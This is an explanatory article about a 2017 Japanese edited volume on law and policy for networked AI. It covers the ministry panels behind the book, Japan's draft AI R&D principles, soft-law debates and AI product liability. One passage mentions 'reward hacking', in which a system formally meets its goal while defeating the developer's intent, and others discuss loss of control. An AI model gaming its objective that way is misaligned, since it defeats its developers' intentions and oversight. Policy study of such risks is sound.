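# AIがつなげる社会 (AI-Connected Society, 2017): a Japanese volume on law and policy for networked AI

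## How the book came out of the ministry's AI panels, 2016–2017

*AIがつなげる社会* (2017), or "AI-Connected Society", is a 389-page Japanese collection of essays on law and policy for artificial intelligence. The Tokyo publisher Kobundo (弘文堂) published it in November 2017 with the subtitle "law and policy in the age of AI networks" (AIネットワーク時代の法・政策). Its editors are the legal scholars Fukuda Masaki (福田雅樹), Hayashi Shuya (林秀弥) and Narihara Satoshi (成原慧). A Chinese edition, with "ethics and law" in place of "law and policy" in its subtitle, followed in 2020, according to *ＡＩネットワークのガバナンスの在り方* (2022), Osaka University's summary of Fukuda's research.

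The book seems meant for educated general readers as much as for lawyers. Hayashi reproduces a description of it on the summary sheet of a research project, *AIネットワークをめぐる競争的エコシステム構築に向けた社会科学研究* ("social science research toward a competitive ecosystem around AI networks"). The description begins with jobs, then covers privacy under everyday data collection, elections that use AI, and the division of rights and responsibilities over AI and robots. Japan's National Diet Library classes the book under artificial intelligence, not law, and public libraries in at least seven prefectures hold a copy.

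### What AI networking means

The volume's unifying idea is AI networking (AIネットワーク化), in which AI systems connect to the internet or another network and work together with other AI systems or with other kinds of systems. For example, a self-driving car with only its own sensors can respond to the stretch of road it is on. If it can also exchange data with sensors and servers on roadside poles, it can help provide the cars behind it with real-time information about the road surface. This example comes from *ＡＩネットワーク化が拓く智連社会（ＷＩＮＳ）*, the April 2016 interim report of the ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議. This study group was part of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省), which is responsible for telecommunications policy.

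The same link can carry mistakes. *ＡＩネットワーク化の影響とリスク* (2016), the second report of the ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議, describes a scenario in which self-driving cars pass false information to one another, or set off reactions in one another, until the traffic system breaks down and accidents follow. An inspector might find nothing wrong with most of the cars, because the problem lies in how they interact. Laws that depend on finding a faulty product or a careless driver are hard to apply to such accidents.

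Fukuda later gave a fuller account of why connection matters in a December 2018 talk, *AIネットワーク化が浸透する社会における法と経済* (福田, 2018). AI systems with different purposes, ages, abilities and training data share one network. Their goals may conflict, which makes the systems hard to coordinate. Users supply data without typing, sometimes without knowing it, and lose track of where it goes. Fukuda would accept that a single offline machine can also break down or learn something wrong, but its failure mostly doesn't spread.

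### From study group to book

In 2015 an earlier ministry panel recommended work on principles for research and development, on privacy, and on the impact and risks of intelligent information technology. In February 2016 the ministry's research institute, the Institute for Information and Communications Policy, set up the study group to act on these recommendations. Sudo Osamu (須藤修), a professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired it, and its members included computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and economists. The group's original name referred to assessing the impact of "ICT intelligentization". At their first meeting the members decided that networks of AI were the central issue, and at the second they formally renamed the group to reflect this.

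Their interim report, dated 15 April 2016, divides AI networking into four stages. In stage one, an AI system helps people without cooperating with other AI systems, though it may well use the internet. In stage two, AI systems form networks with one another, and parts of society begin to adjust automatically. In stage three, people's senses, bodies and brains link up with the networks. In stage four, humans and AI networks coexist so closely that the group compared the networks to air. The group also treated AI in general as a component of such networks, reasoning that most offline systems could technically connect and would probably do so in time. The concept therefore covers nearly all AI, which gave the panel a wide remit but weakened the distinction between connected and unconnected systems that had justified the new name.

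The Mitsubishi Research Institute estimated for the group that AI networking, together with related technologies such as robots and big data, would add 68 trillion yen to Japan's real GDP in 2045 compared with a baseline. The figure is an average of experts' answers, which implied gains ranging from 23 to 111 trillion yen. In some sectors, perhaps only five experts answered.

Two weeks after the interim report, at the G7 ICT ministers' meeting in Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April, Takaichi Sanae, then the minister, proposed that the G7 countries lead an international discussion, with the OECD's help, on the effects of AI networking and on principles for AI development. She circulated a draft of eight such principles from the interim report, and the other countries agreed to her proposal. Tsuchiya (2018), a ministry official, wrote in *Towards AI Network Society* that the ministry went to the G7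 because services that use AI would cross borders over networks. Fukuda argued in 2018 that no customs office can stop a risk that travels over a network, so rules that one country writes alone may not work.

Within five weeks of the Takamatsu meeting, the government had added the search for international principles to both its IT strategy and its growth strategy. On 20 June 2016 the study group published its second report, which listed twenty open tasks, up from fourteen. In October the ministry convened a larger panel, the Conference toward AI Network Society (AIネットワーク社会推進会議), again chaired by Sudo. The panel completed its first report in July 2017, including the draft AI R&D guidelines, a set of non-binding principles for developers, as Sudo recounts in *人工知能がもたらす社会的インパクトと人間の共進化*. The ministry and the OECD then held a joint conference on AI policy on 26 and 27 October, where participants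 from several countries supported further international discussion, according to ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議's *報告書2018* (2018). The book appeared the following month.

### The editors

Two of the three editors had worked inside the institute that set up the study group. Fukuda, born in 1970, took his doctorate in interdisciplinary information studies at the University of Tokyo and had headed the institute's research department. By the time the book came out, he was a professor of information and communications law at Osaka University. Narihara, born in 1982, studied in the same field at the same university. According to the Harvard-Yenching Institute's *Narihara Satoshi*, a profile from his 2023–24 stay there, he was an assistant professor at Tokyo and a senior researcher at the ministry's institute, and later became an associate professor of information law at Kyushu University. In 2016 he had published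 a book on freedom of expression and architecture, meaning technical design as a form of regulation.

Hayashi, who came from the academic side, was born in 1975, trained in law at Kyoto University and was working in Nagoya when the book appeared. He contributed to its origins through the research project on a competitive AI ecosystem, whose project sheet lists the book as its result. The sheet also clearly draws on the ministry's work. It ends with twelve future tasks, which are the first twelve of the study group's twenty, in the same order and, apart from the first, in the same words. "Securing a competitive ecosystem", the phrase behind the project's title, is the third item in both lists.

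Fukuda and Narihara were writing about a policy that their former institute had helped to make. The book is still not a government report, and academic editors can disagree with a panel even when they share its vocabulary.

### The six parts

Hayashi's project sheet gives the titles of all six parts. The National Diet Library's record adds three chapters, with their authors or speakers, and stops at the start of Part II.

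| Part | Title | Chapters in the library's record |
|---|---|---|
| I | General theory | Fukuda, "AI networking" and its governance; roundtable on the effects and risks of AI networking (Itakura, Ema, Kurosaka, Nakanishi, Narihara) |
| II | Research and development | Narihara, principles and guidelines for AI research and development |
| III | Circulation and use of data, information and knowledge | none listed |
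| IV | Privacy and security | none listed |
| V | Basic rules of society in the age of AI networks | none listed |
| VI | Human beings in the age of AI networks | none listed |

The book's arrangement follows the study group's agenda fairly closely. Principles for research and development were the group's first task, and they open the book's specialised parts. Security and personal data were the seventh and eighth tasks and share Part IV. "Basic rules of society", a phrase that also appears in the book, was the tenth. The group added the subject of Part VI in June 2016, when it asked what would become of human work, and even of the idea of a human being, as machines took over tasks and were linked to human bodies.

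### Fukuda's governance framework

According to its subtitle, Fukuda's opening chapter takes a legal and policy perspective "toward the Wisdom Network Society" (智連社会, WINS), the human-centred goal that the ministry's panels had set for AI networking. Hayashi's project sheet outlines the governance scheme, which begins with two preconditions: innovative research and development on AI systems, and fair competition in supplying AI systems or services over AI networks.

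In April 2016, innovative research and fair competition had together been the third of eight basic principles, alongside others such as human dignity and individual autonomy, controllability and transparency, and the participation of all stakeholders. Putting them first makes them preconditions, which come before the principles are weighed against one another. The scheme therefore leans toward letting AI networks grow, though it also leans against the largest suppliers, since competition can limit what they do.

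Governance aims to promote the healthy progress of AI networking, increase its benefits and reduce its risks. The goals behind these aims are to protect users' interests and to keep risks from materialising or spreading to third parties and society. Achieving both should help bring about the Wisdom Network Society.

Fukuda's 2018 talk helps explain why the scheme covers both competition and risk. An AI network can become more useful to each user as more systems and users join it, which economists call a network effect. If a system learns, more users also supply more data, which improves the system and attracts still more users. Both effects benefit users, but they can also concentrate the market and its data in a few companies. Risk can grow in the same way, which Fukuda called a negative network effect, because each new connection is another path for a fault or an attack.

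In 2018 he also explained the "interests of users" more exactly. He meant that anyone should be able to use the AI network service they want safely and with confidence, on affordable and fair terms that reflect what it does and what it costs. The wording resembles that of telephone regulation. It goes well beyond protecting people from accidents, because it treats access to AI networks as something they may come to need to take part in society.

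The name "Wisdom Network Society" is a play on two characters, 知 (knowledge) and 智 (wisdom), both read *chi*. Earlier Japanese policy had aimed at a networked information society and then at a "knowledge society". The study group wanted to go a step further, and defined a series of terms that build on one another. Data are fragments of fact, numbers or characters. Information is data combined to have meaning, and knowledge is a systematic store of both. Intelligence is the function of analysing all of these to create more of them. Wisdom is the human ability to deal with things by using intelligence on that basis. These definitions allow for a machine to have intelligence but reserve wisdom for people.

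On Hayashi's sheet the resulting society has three elements, each with a four-character name:

- *Coexistence of humans and machines* (人機共生): people live together with AI networks.
- *The linking of all wisdom* (総智連環): people freely and safely create, circulate and connect data, information and knowledge, and so form a "network of wisdom".
- *Coordination everywhere* (協調遍在): people, things and events coordinate across distance in every field.

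The sequence is meant to end in a society capable of creative and vigorous development. The ideal is attractive, but almost any policy would fit under these three headings. The eight basic principles of 2016 are more useful to a lawyer, who could at least cite the requirement that technical and institutional means keep AI networks controllable and transparent as an objection to a particular design.

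### The roundtable and scenario analysis

The book's second chapter, subtitled "the significance of scenario analysis", is a conversation on the effects and risks of AI networking. Narihara took part with Itakura Yoichiro (板倉陽一郎), a lawyer, Ema Arisa (江間有沙), who studies science and technology in society, the consultant Kurosaka Tatsuya (クロサカタツヤ) and the data scientist Nakanishi Takafumi (中西崇文). Kurosaka had belonged to the study group, which drew on one of his presentations for its four stages.

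Scenario analysis means describing concrete future uses of AI to find their benefits, risks and legal problems. The study group had tried the method on robots in its June 2016 report. The group argued that ordinary risk assessment relies on experience, and new technology creates risks faster than experience builds up. When nobody can estimate how likely or how large a harm is, people can still imagine several ways it might happen and prepare for them.

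The group sorted the risks into two classes. In the first, the network does not work as it should because of poor security, a fault in the communications network, opacity (nobody can trace why the system acted) or loss of control. In the second, the network harms people's rights and interests or the legal order through accidents, crime, harm to consumers, invasions of privacy, threats to human dignity or threats to democracy. The group wrote two scenarios for each of these ten kinds of risk, and estimated when the risk in each scenario would arise, how probable it was and how much damage it would do. It then noted further risks that might follow, and ways to assess the risk, manage it and inform the people affected.

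Some of the scenarios involve household robots. In one, the owner of a robot dog neglects to update it, a virus infects it, and burglars use it to get into the house. The group rated the probability as high and the damage as medium, and suggested automatic updates. In another, the company behind a robot dog's singing service goes bankrupt, the dog falls silent, and its elderly owner's health suffers from the shock. The group proposed data portability, so that the user's data could move to another service. This harm can occur without any malfunction, and it raises questions of contract and consumer protection that a crash does not. In a third scenario, a household robot and a delivery drone together deliver goods that came up in conversation but that the user never wanted.

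In April the group had expected loss of control only in stage four, with highly autonomous systems. After working through the scenarios, it concluded that small, local losses of control could come as early as stage one. For example, an attacker might hijack a robot's firmware, or a driver whose skills had faded might fail to take over when a partly automated car broke down. The group also concluded that a failure in one robot could set off failures in others through the network, so someone had to address the whole chain of failures.

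The first conclusion holds up well, because one believable case is enough to show that a risk can arrive earlier than expected. The probabilities are less reliable. The group published them as low, medium or high without data behind them, and marked two of the twenty as uncertain. It gave the same rating, low probability and large damage, to a hijacked robot and to a band of abandoned "stray robots" that demand the vote. A scenario can show that a problem is possible and who might be involved, but not how often the problem will occur or whether it should be funded before another. It also doesn't settle who should pay. For a scenario in which someone hijacks the AI linked to another person's brain and commits a crime through that person, the group listed "considering how to attribute responsibility" among its countermeasures.

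The group called the scenarios trial examples and asked people in each field to add to them and keep revising them. Its successor, the Conference toward AI Network Society, widened the method by assessing mainly favourable effects together with risks, field by field and from the user's point of view. Its 2017 report began with town planning, health and the handling of goods.

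## Narihara's chapter on principles for AI research and development

Part II of the book opens with Narihara's chapter "AIの研究開発に関する原則・指針" ("principles and guidelines for AI research and development"). According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Narihara worked at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' institute from November 2015 to February 2018, so he was still there when the book came out. The institute ran the panel that released the draft AI R&D guidelines on 28 July 2017, the date of the ministry's *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017).

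The arguments about the guidelines described here come from the panel's reports, minutes and replies to public comments, not from the chapter. These documents don't show Narihara's own opinion. The minutes of a joint subcommittee meeting on 20 July 2017 list him among the ministry staff present but record no remark from him.

### The nine principles

The guidelines are for developers, meaning anyone who does research and development on AI systems, including a company that offers a network service using AI it built itself. A firm that builds its product on someone else's AI is a developer too, but counts as a user in relation to its supplier. 総務省's July 2017 draft report lists nine principles:

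1. *Collaboration*: developers pay attention to whether their systems can connect and work with others.
2. *Transparency*: developers pay attention to whether people can verify a system's inputs and outputs and explain its results.
3. *Controllability*: developers pay attention to whether people can keep the system under control.
4. *Safety*: developers take care that the system does not harm the life, body or property of users or third parties, for example through its moving parts.
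5. *Security*: developers pay attention to the system's security.
6. *Privacy*: developers take care that the system does not infringe the privacy of users or third parties.
7. *Ethics*: developers respect human dignity and individual autonomy.
8. *User assistance*: developers take care that the system can support users and give them suitable opportunities to choose.
9. *Accountability*: developers try to account for their work to users and other stakeholders.

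The panel intended the principle of collaboration mainly to help AI networks grow, the next six principles to limit risk, and the last two to make AI more acceptable to users. Collaboration was the only new principle. The other eight were already in the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, which Japan took to the G7 in 2016.

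The guidelines define AI as software that can change its own output or program by learning, and any system that contains such software. The drafters focused on this ability to change because developers may be unable to foresee or control the risks it creates. The guidelines cover only systems that can connect to a network, and only development done while connected. The drafters excluded work in closed laboratories and well-secured sandboxes (isolated test environments) to respect academic freedom.

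### The case for soft law

The government may have first planned something firmer. *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (Nation Thailand, April 2016) described the plan as international rules that developers would have to follow. At the panel's international symposium in Japan in March 2017, participants broadly agreed on soft law, meaning guidance without legal force.

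The drafters chose guidance over legislation partly because they wanted principles that many countries could share, and countries can agree on guidance sooner than on a common statute. The technology was also changing quickly and in uncertain directions. The panel wanted to avoid favouring one technique over another or overburdening developers, and it promised to keep revising the text. The drafters added, in 総務省's replies to a later consultation, that AI was still in its infancy and that legislation might discourage people from developing or using it.

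Other institutions disagreed about legislation at the time. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose civil-law rules on robots, including a register of "smart" robots and rules on compensation for harm. The British House of Commons science committee had considered comprehensive regulation premature but wanted close scrutiny to begin immediately. The Japanese panel's position was closer to the British committee's.

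Soft law suits the research stage fairly well. To punish a breach, a legislature has to describe it in advance, which is difficult when a system's behaviour can change after release and nobody has seen most of the harms it might cause. The case for soft law weakens as products reach homes and hospitals, where people can identify particular harms. Inaba Shinichiro (稲葉振一郎), a panel member, made a similar point in July 2017. He expected practical use would probably need binding law, and thought developers were nervous partly because the panel had written guidelines for them before writing any for users.

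### Asilomar and Ethically Aligned Design

Two other sets of principles appeared while the panel was drafting. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that supports research on safe and beneficial AI, published the 23 Asilomar AI Principles in February 2017 after a meeting in California. More than 3,600 people, mostly AI and robotics researchers, had signed them by that summer. The IEEE, an international engineering association, had published the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design* in December 2016. This discussion document for engineers was meant to lead to technical standards.

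The Japanese draft differs most clearly in its emphasis on connection. Its collaboration principle concerns AI systems and covers common data formats, open protocols and fair licensing of essential patents, whereas the Asilomar principles call for cooperation among AI researchers. In a comparison table that the ministry prepared in 2019, the row for collaboration among AI systems is blank for Asilomar and *Ethically Aligned Design*. The table uses the 2019 edition of the IEEE document, so it is only indirect evidence about the 2016 version.

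The Asilomar principles address very advanced AI more directly, with separate items on superintelligence, self-improving systems, and avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons. The Japanese panel wrote a single list to cover all kinds of learning systems. The draft replies show that when a member of the public asked for rules against arming AI or letting it copy itself, the drafters pointed to their commentary on the ethics and controllability principles. The ethics commentary asked developers to bear international human rights and humanitarian law in mind. A footnote in the controllability commentary covers "reward hacking", in which a system formally achieves its goal in a way that defeats the developer's intention. The panel had therefore considered the technical danger, but it gave developers a much milder instruction about weapons than the Asilomar group did.

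### A care robot under the principles

The panel ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 asked in its *報告書2017（案）* (2017) whether people would accept care from robots. A hypothetical care robot raises both that question and the problem of connected systems whose goals conflict.

Suppose the robot is used in the home of an 85-year-old woman. It helps her out of bed, reminds her to take her medicine, and exchanges data with a hospital's monitoring service, a pharmacy and an electronic door lock, all from different companies. One night its sensors detect a possible fall. The robot alerts the hospital and sends the lock a command to open for the ambulance crew, but the door stays shut.

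Under the collaboration principle, the robot's maker should have used common standards so that the lock could recognise the command. Under the transparency principle, engineers should be able to find out afterwards what each system received and sent. The fullest record would include video from the bedroom, health readings and conversations with visitors. The drafters take privacy to cover undisturbed private life, personal data and the secrecy of communications, and such a record would affect all three. Collecting better evidence about the accident would therefore reduce the woman's privacy.

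Controllability causes more trouble. In their commentary, the drafters suggested that people or other trustworthy AI supervise a system and be able to stop it, disconnect it from the network or repair it. A remote supervisor needs to see some of what is happening in the house. Disconnecting a faulty robot may protect the hospital's network, but it also cuts off the woman's call for help. If another company's AI ordered the disconnection, the robot's maker can't fully explain it without that company's cooperation. The drafters did not expect developers to disclose algorithms, source code or training data, and they wanted trade secrets and privacy to be respected.

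A careful maker might keep short recordings inside the home, send out only an alert and a few readings, and fit a stop button that halts the robot's arms but leaves the emergency call working. A competitor might stream video to a control room all night, after assessing the privacy risk and explaining its choice. Both could plausibly claim to have followed the guidelines. When a commenter asked the drafters to put ethics first, they replied that the order of the principles showed no hierarchy of values. They instead placed human dignity in the basic philosophy at the start of the document.

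The drafters told researchers that a properly informed person's consent could satisfy the privacy principle for that person. The woman's consent to recording therefore wouldn't cover the nurse who visits in the morning.

### What developers and researchers objected to

The panel held one consultation from December 2016 to January 2017 and another in June and July 2017. Some of the complaints were about vague terms. The first consultation paper did not define AI because researchers disagreed about its meaning. Commenters replied that software companies could not tell whether the guidelines applied to them, and the panel added its definition. Others wanted published examples of compliance. The drafters declined to list examples in the guidelines and left standards bodies to publish recommended models, because good practice would vary by field and change quickly.

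One commenter raised a more basic doubt about controllability, pointing out that nobody could be sure of stopping an AI system safely, and suggested a principle about which risks society should accept. The drafters replied in writing that developers should do what their technology allows and be open about the limits of their control. Another commenter asked whether deep learning counts as transparent if the researcher knows what data went in and how the training worked. The drafters said it does, provided the developer can verify the inputs and outputs, explain the results and account for them to users. These are reasonable answers for a voluntary code, but they leave the developer to judge whether its own explanation is good enough.

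People may agree on terms and still disagree about what they mean. Hatakeyama and Oiso later compared the ministry's AI principles with international ones in *AI 原則の国際的な潮流と日本のAI 原則の特質* and found differences between items that look identical, including on emergencies and sustainability.

Enforcement became weaker during the drafting. In the first consultation, the panel suggested that one way to make the principles effective would be for an independent expert body to certify AI using information that developers volunteered. A commenter objected that certification would discourage free development. The drafters deleted the example, explaining that readers might mistake it for a compulsory public scheme. I think this was the most damaging concession in the process, because outside certification would have given users a reason to trust what a company said about itself.

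University researchers worried about the practical burden and asked for an exemption for advanced research. They argued that an ordinary laboratory could not realistically cut itself off from the network completely. The drafters refused to separate researchers from developers because research and development now overlap. They also replied that the guidelines did not forbid connected experiments, though researchers who connected their systems should pay attention to the principles. A secure sandbox remained outside the scope even if it used a network.

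The sharpest dispute was about artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle many kinds of task instead of one. The panel's definition "could include" it. At the July meeting, Yamamoto, attending for IBM Japan, objected that this was almost the same as including it. He argued that general AI had no prospect of practical use yet, and that a company that took non-binding guidelines seriously would feel bound by them.

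Oya Takehiro (大屋雄裕), a legal scholar, replied that if general AI was really so distant, covering it could not hinder anyone's present work, and that the panel could amend the text if a problem appeared. He also thought general AI was likely to be more dangerous than specialised AI, because it has no fixed purpose from which people can predict its behaviour. Hori Koichi (堀浩一), the panel's technical adviser, disputed that general AI was distant, since researchers had already begun working toward it in stages.

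Itakura, the lawyer from the book's roundtable, responded to the worry that guidelines would chill research. He argued that without them, company lawyers and university ethics committees with little knowledge of AI might strictly limit research on general AI because the idea sounded frightening. Excluding general AI from the principles would also let developers escape them by calling ordinary products general AI. I find the first argument the strongest reply to IBM, because it compares the guidelines with the informal controls researchers would otherwise face, not with complete freedom.

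Google's representative suggested leaving general AI to a later stage of work. Ema proposed keeping it in the definition but treating it separately in the section on scope, as the Future of Life Institute and the IEEE had done. The panel kept its definition but recorded the minority view in the main text. It also changed a sentence to call further discussion of the definition "necessary" rather than "expected", as IBM's representative and Oya had both requested.

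Fear of chilling innovation could also count against soft law. In the later consultation, a commenter opposed improvised, unpredictable soft law, arguing that it would reduce investment, and preferred well-designed legislation. The drafters repeated that legislation might chill innovation. Neither side offered evidence of actual investment decisions. But the commenter had a point about predictability, since a firm can plan around a clear statute more easily than around guidance that the panel promises to keep revising.

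### From architecture to meta-design

Narihara came to AI from studying free expression and architecture (regulation by technical design), the subjects of his 2016 book 『表現の自由とアーキテクチャ』. He had earlier written a two-part study of Lawrence Lessig, the American legal scholar known for arguing that computer code can regulate behaviour much as law does. For example, a person can disobey a law against copying a film and risk punishment, but software that blocks the copying removes that option, perhaps without the person noticing.

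Seen this way, the AI guidelines are largely advice about architecture. Someone who designs a care robot decides what its owner can stop, see and keep private. The drafters included "privacy by design" in the privacy principle, asking developers to consider privacy throughout development. They also described the choices offered under user assistance as nudges, designs that steer people without forcing them. In 2017, Narihara published an article on personal data and architecture that used privacy nudges and privacy by design as its two examples. That overlap is the best clue to what he brought to the subject, but it doesn't show what he argued in the chapter.

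In March 2018, days after leaving the institute, he spoke at an IEEE event in Tokyo on *Ethically Aligned Design*, networking and the use of AI. His English article "AI Networking and its Governance: Autonomy, Complexity and Meta-Design" followed in 2020. In design theory, meta-design means designing the conditions under which other people continue to design. The term fits AI networks well because users and data continue to shape a learning system after its release, and no single company designs the whole network. A government can therefore at best influence how others design and adjust the parts.

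Also in 2020, Narihara co-edited 『人工知能と人間・社会』 ("artificial intelligence, humans and society") with Fukuda, Oya, Inaba and two others. Its third chapter is on the design of architecture and law in an AI network society. Kyushu University's notice of the book doesn't list chapter authors, but the chapter's title combines Narihara's older subject with the vocabulary of the 2017 volume. In his comment in the notice, he described the book as examining how people and society will change as AI develops, and how they might live with it.

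Architecture and autonomy still appear in the titles of Narihara's work. A chapter for a Cambridge handbook on human–robot interaction, listed as forthcoming in 2024, discusses personal autonomy and machine autonomy. His subjects have also moved from principles for developers toward legal responsibility for deployed systems. He wrote about discrimination by AI in 2022 and platform companies' civil liability for the design of their architecture in 2023.

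According to the KAKEN database of Japanese research grants, he also belongs to a Waseda University research project led by Tsuchida Kazuhiro (土田和博) and scheduled for 2024 to 2027. Its topics are competition law, AI regulation, rules that apply before harm occurs, and co-regulation, in which government and industry share the work of making and enforcing rules. Co-regulation usually relies on industry codes, so joining the project doesn't mean that Narihara has given up on soft law. But the project covers a wider range of options than the panel did in 2017, when it mostly weighed voluntary guidance against legislation.

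## Liability, privacy and competition in the volume

Hirano Susumu (平野晋), a product liability scholar at Chuo University, wrote the book's chapter on "product liability law in the age of AI networks" (pages 260–279), which he cites in *AIネットワークと製造物責任* (2018). Oya (大屋), the legal philosopher who answered IBM's representative on general AI, wrote "personhood and responsibility" (pages 344–361), according to Oya's later paper *AGIと社会と人類と*. Yuasa Harumichi (湯淺墾道), of the Institute of Information Security, wrote on AI networks, political participation and policy decisions, according to his December 2018 slides for a ministry panel. The National Diet Library's record lists no author for a chapter on privacy or competition.

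Hirano and Oya each cite their own chapter for one narrow point. Hirano's point is how badly a product liability finding can hurt a manufacturer's reputation, and Oya's is whether AI systems on one network are separate individuals. The fuller arguments below come from their other papers. Like the editors, Hirano had taken part in the ministry's policy work, as deputy chair of its study group and chair of a subcommittee of the group's successor.

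### A water heater that learns

Suppose a company sells a home water heater that takes instructions over the internet. A second company's AI service decides when and how much to heat the water, learning from the household's habits and electricity prices. The system works well for two years. Then one evening the service sends a setting it has never used, and water at 65°C runs into the bath and scalds a guest.

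The guest could sue for negligence, the general rule of Japanese tort law, and would have to prove that a company breached a duty of care and that the breach caused the burn. Nobody at the AI company chose 65°C, and perhaps nobody expected it. Oya's February 2016 handout, *自律と責任における顕教と密教*, lists as a typical worry that the designer may not be at fault if a system's learning is unpredictable. Blaming the owner instead would defeat the purpose of the service, which people buy so that they can stop watching the temperature. Oya points out, however, that courts now consider what a defendant could have known or should have expected, rather than what the defendant actually had in mind. An engineer who never imagined 65°C could still be at fault if a competent engineer would have capped the temperature range.

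The guest's other option is a claim under the Product Liability Act of 1994, which bases liability on a defect in the product instead of fault. The Act vaguely defines a defect as a lack of the safety a product should ordinarily have, given its characteristics, its foreseeable use and the time when the manufacturer delivered it. Hirano's February 2018 slides on robots quote a government official who told the Diet in June 1994 that the test was the safety an ordinary person, whether manufacturer or consumer, expects.

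The Act applies only to movable, tangible things, which include the heater but not the AI service on its own. The guest can therefore sue the heater's manufacturer without proving negligence, but would have to prove it in a claim against the AI company.

Timing is also a problem, because the Act covers defects that existed when the product left the manufacturer, and the dangerous setting came two years later. Hirano notes that internet updates may widen a manufacturer's duties after sale, because the manufacturer can now reach its customers and their machines. The guest probably has a simpler argument, that the heater was unsafe from the first day because it would apply any temperature setting it received.

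### Testing the design

That argument is a claim of a design defect, a fault shared by every heater built to the same plans. Japanese courts and scholars distinguish it from a manufacturing defect, where one unit departs from the plans, and from a failure to warn.

In most American courts, the injured person has to describe a reasonable alternative design and show that leaving it out was unreasonable. The second step matters because almost anyone can think of an improvement after an accident, and some improvements create new dangers or spoil the product. Hirano finds the same kind of comparison between designs in Japanese judgments.

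Here the guest might propose a valve that mixes in cold water above 45°C, regardless of the network's commands. Hirano's slides mention the Hand formula, an American negligence test that can be used to judge such a proposal roughly. Under the formula, a company should take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. Suppose the valve costs 2,000 yen per heater, and without it one heater in 10,000 causes a burn costing 30 million yen. The expected loss is 3,000 yen per heater, so the manufacturer should have fitted the valve. If the valve also slowed the kitchen tap, at a cost of 1,500 yen to each household, the total burden would be 3,500 yen and the manufacturer could defend leaving it out.

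Hirano adds that liability should encourage whoever can reduce the danger most cheaply. For example, customers want takeaway coffee hot and can easily avoid spilling it, so he would leave the loss with the person who spills. A bath guest could also test the water by hand, but doesn't know that an AI service sets the temperature, let alone that it has changed, so the manufacturer seems better placed to prevent the burn. A warning label would not be enough if the manufacturer could reasonably have removed the danger by design.

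The heater's manufacturer might reply that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would learn. Japanese law excuses a manufacturer who proves that the defect could not have been recognised with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time of delivery, but courts have read this defence narrowly. In 2005 the Tokyo High Court rejected it in a case about toxic fish, although the defendant argued that no quick, simple test for the toxin existed anywhere. The court held that the defence covers only defects nobody could recognise, so a known danger does not qualify even if nobody could remove it. The ministry's guidelines warned publicly that learning systems change unpredictably, so the manufacturer would struggle to call that danger unknown.

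### The manufacturer's claim against the AI company

If the guest cannot say exactly what went wrong, the malfunction doctrine in American law lets a court infer a defect from circumstantial evidence. The plaintiff shows that accidents of this kind usually come from a defect and that other causes are unlikely.

A 2013 decision by a federal court in California relaxed the second requirement. A driver said that her Toyota Camry had sped up by itself and hit a building, while Toyota said she had pressed the wrong pedal. The experts couldn't settle the question, but the judge let the case go to a jury, partly because the car's software kept no record of its failures. Hirano takes this as a warning to companies that build AI into products without keeping records. The ruling did not find Toyota liable, and he is unsure how many other courts will follow it. In Japan, the Tokyo High Court did not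 require proof of a specific defect in a 2013 case about a military helicopter whose engine lost power in normal use.

If the heater's manufacturer loses and pays the guest, it can seek recourse (求償) from the AI company. Hirano sees the greatest danger at this stage. The manufacturer must prove that the AI caused the accident, and the inference that helped the guest may not be enough. A court can infer that something in the heater failed without deciding whether it was the sensor, the valve or the AI's instruction. If the system is opaque, or the cause lies in an interaction between several systems, the manufacturer may have no way to find out what failed. Connected cars are harder still, because the fault may lie in the roadside equipment, which may contain another AI.

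Hirano thinks this outcome would be unfair to the manufacturer and would weaken deterrence. An AI company that never pays for accidents has little reason to make its service safer. It can also charge too little for the service, which leads people to use it too much. Manufacturers of useful products may leave the market. Hirano compares these manufacturers to victims of deliberate friendly fire. The problem could worsen as cars become automated, because he expects manufacturers to bear a growing share of liability for accidents.

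Hirano accepts that it may be fair for the manufacturer to pay in some cases, such as when it designed the product together with the AI supplier. He also suggests that manufacturers press suppliers to make their AI systems more transparent and controllable before buying them. A contract could also require the supplier to keep records, or divide the cost of unexplained accidents in advance. These options weaken Hirano's argument when a large manufacturer can choose among several suppliers. They help a small manufacturer much less if it depends on a dominant AI company and has to accept its terms.

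### Morita's economic analysis

In a March 2017 discussion paper for a government research institute, Morita Hatsuru (森田果) applied the economic analysis of law to the same problem. He was concerned that uncertainty about liability might be discouraging some AI developers. He argued that because perfect AI is impossible, accidents will often have two causes, one on the developer's side and one on the user's. Economists call this bilateral care, because both parties can reduce the risk.

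The law should therefore not automatically place the whole loss on one party. Users would have less financial reason to install updates or check the water if the heater's manufacturer paid for every burn, and the manufacturer would have less reason to fit a valve if it paid for none. Under a negligence rule, the manufacturer can avoid liability by taking proper care, and users then bear the remaining losses, so both have a reason to be careful. Reducing compensation when victims contribute to their own injuries has a similar effect.

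Japanese law already has both kinds of rule, so Morita's analysis suggests that it is broadly adequate for AI accidents, whereas Hirano's points to a gap in it. But Hirano cites Morita as sharing his concern about recourse and as noting how hard it is to divide responsibility when several parties jointly cause harm. Negligence rules create the right incentives only if a court can tell who was careless, so the problem Hirano raises also affects Morita's solution when nobody can reconstruct what the AI did.

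### Oya on personhood

Some accidents may be no one's fault, because the designer, the manufacturer and the user could all have behaved reasonably. One proposal is to make the AI a legal person that can owe compensation. A common objection is that a machine has no mind, so it can't be responsible for anything.

Oya argued in 2016 that this objection rests on a misunderstanding of how the law already works. Companies have no souls, yet they own property, make contracts and pay damages. Courts now use fault largely as a condition for deciding who should bear a loss after the event, so it can apply to something with no inner life. Some laws, such as Japan's statute on nuclear accidents, impose liability without fault. Legislators could likewise attribute responsibility to AI if doing so distributed burdens well.

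In a stranger example from Oya's later article, the estate of someone who dies in Japan automatically becomes a legal person if nobody knows whether there are heirs. This legal person consists only of property, and if an heir appears, the law treats it as never having existed. Lawmakers created this rule to prevent a scramble for the dead person's belongings.

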